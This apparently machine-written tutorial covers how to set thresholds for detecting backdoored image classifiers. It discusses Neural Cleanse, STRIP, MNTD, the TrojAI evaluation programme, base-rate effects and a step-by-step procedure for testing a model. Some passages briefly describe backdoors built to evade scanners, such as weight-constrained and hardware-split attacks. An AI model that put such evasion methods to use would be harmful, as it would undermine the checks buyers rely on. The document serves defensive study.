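| Fixed convention | Neural Cleanse flags an anomaly index above 2 | Nothing beyond the test itself | The false positive rate differs between collections of models |
| Percentile of clean scores | STRIP estimates the entropy that only 1% of clean pictures fall below | Clean images, or clean models for a validation-level test | Extreme percentiles need large samples |
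| p-value | MM-BD flags a model if p is below 0.05 | Enough classes to fit a null distribution | The fitted distribution may be wrong |
| Clean surrogate model | TRODO takes its threshold from one clean model | A clean model for a similar task | One model can't show how much clean models differ |
| Classifier trained on labelled models | MNTD and Cassandra learn to separate clean models from Trojaned ones | A large collection of both | It may fail on models that somebody trained differently |

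A fixed cut-off can be unreliable. With the usual cut-off of 2, Neural Cleanse's false positive rate ranged from 0% in the BAN experiments to about 94% on the road-sign models that Harikumar and colleagues trained.

The number of classes has a large effect. Suppose that the mask sizes of clean classes were normally distributed and independent, and that the defender knew their true mean and spread. Neural Cleanse flags only small masks, so a clean class fails if its mask is more than 2 standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of 2.3%. The chance that at least one of K clean classes fails is

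1 − (1 − 0.0228)^K

The false positive rate per model is 21% for a ten-class model and 63% for a model that classifies the 43 German road signs. To keep it at 5%, the defender would have to raise the cut-off to 2.57 for ten classes and 3.04 for 43. Real mask sizes aren't normally distributed or independent, and estimating the median and spread from only ten masks adds further error, so these cut-offs are only a starting point.

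*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored. That is a misreading of the cut-off, because the 95% is how often a single clean value falls within 2 standard deviations of the mean, in either direction. The probability that a flagged model is backdoored also depends on the number of classes and on how common backdoored models are.

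With the conventional threshold, Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model. Qiu and colleagues prove that the index is always 0.67 when there are only two classes. The median of two mask sizes is halfway between them, so both sizes are the same distance from it. That distance is also the median absolute deviation, so the index is 1 ÷ 1.4826 whatever the sizes are.

A p-value can account for the number of classes, but it is only as accurate as the null distribution used to compute it. For instance, MM-BD raised false alarms on CIFAR-10 more than twice as often as its cut-off implied.

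A percentile avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but for a test of whole models, the sample has to consist of clean models. A thousand clean images run through one model still say little about how other clean models would score. If a test flags none of n independent clean models, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If a detector raises no false alarms on 20 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. With 60 models the upper limit falls to 4.9%, and with about 300 it falls to 1%. Most of the evaluations in earlier sections used far fewer than 300 clean models per setting, so a reported rate of 0% is often compatible with a true rate of several percent. A defender who has only one surrogate model can train more clean models from different random seeds and use their scores as the sample.

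### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

Clean samples are easier to obtain for tests of incoming images. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for setting the cut-off that limits the false positive rate of almost any per-image score. The rule flags scores above the cut-off, so a defender using STRIP would reverse the sign of the entropy.

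The defender chooses α, the highest false positive rate they will accept, and δ, the risk that the guarantee fails because the clean sample was unrepresentative. They then compute the scores of n clean images and pick the cut-off λ for which

share of clean scores up to λ = 1 − α + ε, where ε = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ (2n))

With 1,000 clean images and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043. If α is 5%, the required share is 0.95 + 0.043 = 0.993, so the defender sets λ so that only 7 of the 1,000 clean scores are above it. The margin ε allows for sampling error.

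The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the difference between a sample and the population it comes from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the sample below any value is within ε of the true share, for all values at once. The true share of clean scores below λ is therefore at least

(1 − α + ε) − ε = 1 − α

which leaves at most α above it. Nothing in this argument depends on the network, the trigger or the way the test computes its score.

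The limit on the share of clean pictures rejected is guaranteed only if the clean sample and future clean pictures are independent draws from the same distribution, and pictures from a camera often aren't. The scores also have to be continuous, but SCALE-UP's score, for example, takes only a few values. Even when these conditions hold, the limit applies to clean pictures as a whole. If pictures of a rare sign make up 1% of the clean pictures, a filter could reject all of them and still meet a 5% limit.

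The guarantee also requires α to be larger than ε, so with 1,000 images it can't cover a rate below 4.3%. Guaranteeing 1% with this formula takes more than 18,000 images. When α is too small for the sample, Xian and colleagues set the cut-off at the highest clean score, but their theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

A simpler calculation works when the cut-off is the highest of n clean scores. The chance that the true false positive rate exceeds α is then (1 − α)^n, which for α = 1% falls below 5% at 299 images. The general formula requires many more images because it has to hold for every possible cut-off at once. However, a filter that uses the highest score as its cut-off may miss more triggered images.

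Neither calculation guarantees that the test will catch anything. A defender doesn't know how triggered pictures will score, and Xian and colleagues point out that no guarantee on detection is possible without some assumption about them. They derive the best possible test for a simplified case, with normally distributed data, a linear classifier, and a trigger that adds a fixed pattern of known strength. For real networks, they replace it with the distance between a picture's features f and the clean average μ:

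score = (f − μ)ᵀ·M⁻¹·(f − μ)

The matrix M describes how the features of clean pictures vary together. A late layer has hundreds of features, so an estimate of M from 1,000 pictures is unstable. The method therefore mixes the estimate with a matrix that treats all features alike.

If a defender uses the same clean pictures to compute μ and M and to set the cut-off, the scores of those pictures will tend to be too low, because they were also used to define what counts as normal. The defender can avoid this by computing μ and M from half of the clean pictures and setting the cut-off with the other half.

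The table gives the AUC for four of the ten attacks on image classifiers in the main test.

| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | Feature distance, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, road signs | Feature distance, road signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trojaning attack of 2018 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Patch that works only on chosen source classes | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
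| Adap-Patch | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

For an ordinary patch, the new score is no better than STRIP. It helps with triggers that stop working when pictures are blended or that depend on the rest of the picture. An AUC of 0.71 is still poor, and a filter with that AUC might catch few triggered pictures if false alarms are limited to 5%.

### Three early detectors with their own cut-offs

In 2022, Qiu and colleagues reran the published code of Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on simple backdoors that each method was supposed to detect. For Neural Cleanse and ABS, the trigger was a white square or triangle that covered 3.5% of the picture and worked on every class.

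One study tested Neural Cleanse on four large architectures, training a clean model and a Trojaned model of each on CIFAR-10 and another such pair on German road signs. The attack success rate was above 99% in every Trojaned model. Neural Cleanse separated the clean model from the Trojaned one in only one of the eight pairs, a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two pairs and passed both in the other five. In deeper networks, the recovered patterns looked less like the trigger and more like the target class. Eight pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a cut-off of 2 suits a 100-layer network.

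ABS flags a model if a recovered trigger succeeds on more than 88% of clean images. In the re-evaluation, it missed models whose training data was 11% poisoned, although the real trigger worked more than 99% of the time. The missed models' scores were close to those of clean models.

Lowering the cut-off wouldn't have solved the problem, because no threshold could reliably separate the Trojaned models' scores from the clean models' scores. Qiu and colleagues planted a backdoor while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean model. The highest success rate of a recovered trigger was then 21.8% for a Trojaned ResNet18 model on CIFAR-10 and 21.2% for the clean one. With VGG16, the clean model scored higher than the Trojaned one.

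MNTD had the opposite problem, since its scores separated the models well but its threshold didn't. It trains a classifier on the outputs of thousands of small clean and Trojaned models, and its reported AUCs were good. The published code used the median score of the test models as the threshold. That is close to ideal when half the test models are Trojaned, but a buyer with one suspect model has no such test set. When Qiu and colleagues used the median of the training models instead, accuracy fell to between 49.8% and 52.5%, about the same as guessing. For one of the digit classifiers, the training median was −4.69 and the test medians were 15.70 and 17.39, so practically every test model scored above the threshold.

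The difference came from how the models were trained. The CIFAR-10 models used to train MNTD had an average clean accuracy of 39%, compared with 61% for those used to test it. MNTD's scores rose as a model was trained for longer, whether or not it had a backdoor. In a test with VGG11 networks, the AUC was 0.43 when clean and Trojaned models had both trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). It was 0.13 when the clean models had trained for 100 epochs, because the scores then mostly reflected the length of training.

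Qiu and colleagues judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three. MNTD had done well on the Odyssey models, so it can work when the defender's labelled models closely match the suspect ones. A defender can check for a close match by training a few clean models the way the supplier says it trained the suspect one, and seeing whether the detector classifies them as clean.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

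Researchers who test their own detector can adjust it until it works on the models they have. The TrojAI programme made this harder by keeping the test models secret. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. The scenario was a buyer who receives a finished model and must decide whether to trust it. A second phase from 2022 added more kinds of models and methods for removing backdoors.

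The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. For most detection rounds, it divided the models into three sets:

- It published the training set, with labels, so that teams could build their detectors.
- It kept the test set on its own computers and used it for the leaderboard.
- It also kept a holdout set back, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

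A team could submit its detector, packaged as a software container, at most about once every 12 hours. NIST ran it on isolated machines without internet access and returned the scores. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST did not give teams the test models because people could then have inspected them by hand, and the programme wanted detectors that work automatically. Over the programme, the evaluation team built 19,264 models for images, text, malware detection and other tasks, about half of them Trojaned. Later rounds gave teams fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one Trojaned, which left them very little to set a threshold with.

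#### How the scoring changed the detectors

Each detector returned a probability p that a model was Trojaned. The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a Trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all models. A detector that always returns 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.999 results in a cross-entropy of 6.9 for that model, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9, although both produce the same false alarm.

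Teams therefore spent much of their effort adjusting the probabilities. In the image round of September 2022, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. The programme later made AUC its main measure, which removed the incentive to adjust the probabilities but left the choice of threshold untested.

#### Results on image classifiers

The table gives the lowest cross-entropy any single submission achieved in the first four full image rounds, and the cross-entropy from combining each team's best detector. Lower values are better.

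| Image round | Models in the test set | Best single detector | Combined detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.303 | 0.260 |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.300 | 0.204 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.322 | 0.228 |

The best detectors did far better than guessing and met the target in all four rounds. Combining detectors helped in three of them. However, the evaluation team trained the combination on labelled models from the test set, using different models for training and scoring each time. A buyer would need a similar labelled collection to combine detectors this way.

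For a closer analysis, Reese and colleagues selected detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85. In February 2021, only two teams had detectors that qualified, with average AUCs of 0.902 and 0.912. In September 2022, six teams had 96 between them, with an average AUC of 0.924. These averages leave out the weaker detectors, so they reflect what good detectors could do rather than typical performance. The report describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

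Detection accuracy varied a lot with the kind of model. In the September 2022 round, the selected detectors correctly classified 86.9% of models with more than 15 classes but only 76.2% of those with fewer. One team's detectors correctly classified 95.1% of ResNet50 models, 77.4% of vision transformers and 67.2% of MobileNet v2 models. Patches were also harder to detect than colour filters applied to the whole picture. Accuracy dropped by more than 20% when a Trojaned model had no filter among its triggers.

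Some patterns reversed between rounds. Trojaned models with low accuracy were harder to detect in February 2021, while models with high accuracy were harder in September 2022.

#### Overfitting and sensitive settings

The evaluation team tested detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 image rounds on the models from all three rounds to see how specialized the detectors were. Many did well only on the round they were built for. For example, the ARM-UCSD team's detectors performed well on the December models and poorly on the other two sets. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's detectors generalized better with each round, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme.

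The same team's submissions to the February 2021 round show ordinary overfitting. The second, third and fourth did very well on the published training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and was the first to reach the target. The evaluation team plotted results for three teams and found no sign that test scores were much better than holdout scores, so those teams apparently hadn't tuned their detectors to the secret test set.

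A detector's own settings matter as well. In one experiment, the evaluation team retrained a strong detector, with an AUC of 0.987, using 128 different learning rates, and ran each version on 119 models. These weren't image classifiers. (The report describes them as object detectors, but the attacks it names belong to a round on PDF malware.)

| Models | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
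| Clean | 7,552 | 707 | 9.4% |
| Trojaned | 7,680 | 852 | 11.1% |

Wrong verdicts occurred over much of the range of learning rates, so no part of it was clearly safe to recommend. A defender who retrains a detector for a new kind of model should expect to measure the detector's error rates again.

### What an alarm means when Trojaned models are rare

About half of TrojAI's models were Trojaned, a proportion that is useful for comparing detectors but very different from that in an ordinary collection of downloaded models. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 models are Trojaned, and that a test has a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate.

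| | Trojaned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Passed | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 59 alarms, or 15%, are correct. If half of the models were Trojaned, 95% of the alarms from the same test would be correct.

For an alarm to be more likely right than wrong in the 1% case, the false positive rate has to be below 0.9%. To be reasonably sure of that, a defender would need to test about 330 clean models without a false alarm, which is more than most can train. A second test is usually more practical. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, running it on the 59 flagged models would leave 8 Trojaned models and 2 or 3 clean ones flagged. Two versions of trigger inversion wouldn't be independent, though, since both could find the same natural Trojan.

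### What a pass leaves open

In the same example, a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.1%. But the 90% true positive rate applies only to attacks like the ones in the evaluation. If the test catches 20% of the backdoors that a real attacker would plant, a pass lowers the probability only to 0.8%. The defender can estimate the false positive rate from clean models, but estimating the true positive rate always requires a guess about the attacker.

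The backdoor may also lie partly outside what the defender tested. HAMLOCK, an attack from 2026, splits the backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it, and its models passed standard scanners. BadBone, also from 2026, plants a backdoor that stays dormant until a user adapts the model to a new task. A pass therefore applies only to the model version and hardware that the defender tested.

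### A procedure for testing a model

The following order puts inexpensive checks first and uses tests that look for different traces.

1. *Decide what to look for.* Write down the kinds of trigger that matter, who could have tampered with the model, and the false positive rate that is acceptable for the whole procedure. Choose the settings and cut-offs before looking at the suspect model's scores.
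2. *Check the model's origin and its data.* Make sure the file matches the one the supplier published. If the training images are available, run a batch-level test on each class. If the supplier started from a public model, compare the weights with the original.
3. *Prepare comparison models.* Train at least 20 clean models with the same architecture and similar data, and preferably 60 or more. Train others with planted patches of different sizes and poisoning rates to estimate the true positive rate. If this is too expensive, use a published cut-off and treat both error rates as unknown.
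4. *Test the model.* Start with a margin or last-layer test, which can take less than a minute. Run trigger inversion with clean images even if the first test raises no alarm. Add a search in the network's features if the trigger might not be a patch.
5. *Protect the model in use.* Add a per-image test and set its cut-off with clean pictures from the camera that the system will use. Count the alarms in each batch as well.
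6. *Test again after any change.* Fine-tuning, compression and a move to different hardware all call for a new test.

Running several tests increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of three tests has a false positive rate of 5% and any one of them can reject a model, the combined rate can be as high as 15%. The defender can use a stricter cut-off for each test, or investigate after one alarm and reject the model only if further evidence supports it.

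After an alarm, the defender should keep the model out of use and repeat the test with another random seed and other clean images. If the test recovered a pattern, they should try it on independently trained clean models and look for it in the training data before accusing the supplier.

The safest remedy is to train a new model from scratch on data that the defender trusts. If that isn't possible, they can try to repair the model and measure the result with TrojAI's *fidelity* score:

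fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair lowers attack success from 98% to 5% and accuracy from 94% to 91%, the fidelity is 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.92. The defender usually has only the recovered pattern to test with, so fidelity against the real trigger may be lower. Reese and colleagues warn that no repair method guarantees complete removal, and that repairing a clean model after a false alarm lowers its accuracy with no benefit.

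The written result should let somebody else judge the verdict. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and test | Road-sign classifier with 43 classes, version 2.1; Neural Cleanse with 10 clean images per class |
| Score and threshold | Anomaly index 4.1; cut-off 3.04 |
| How the defender set the threshold | Normal approximation for a 5% false positive rate over 43 classes, then checked on clean models |
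| Clean sample | 60 models with the same architecture and different random seeds |
| False positive rate | 2 of 60, or 3.3% (95% interval 0.4% to 11.5%) |
| True positive rate | 41 of 50, or 82% (95% interval 69% to 91%), for fixed patches covering 1% to 3% of the picture |
| Other tests | Margin test, no alarm |
| Verdict | Flagged; suspected target class "speed limit"; recovered pattern not yet tried on other models |
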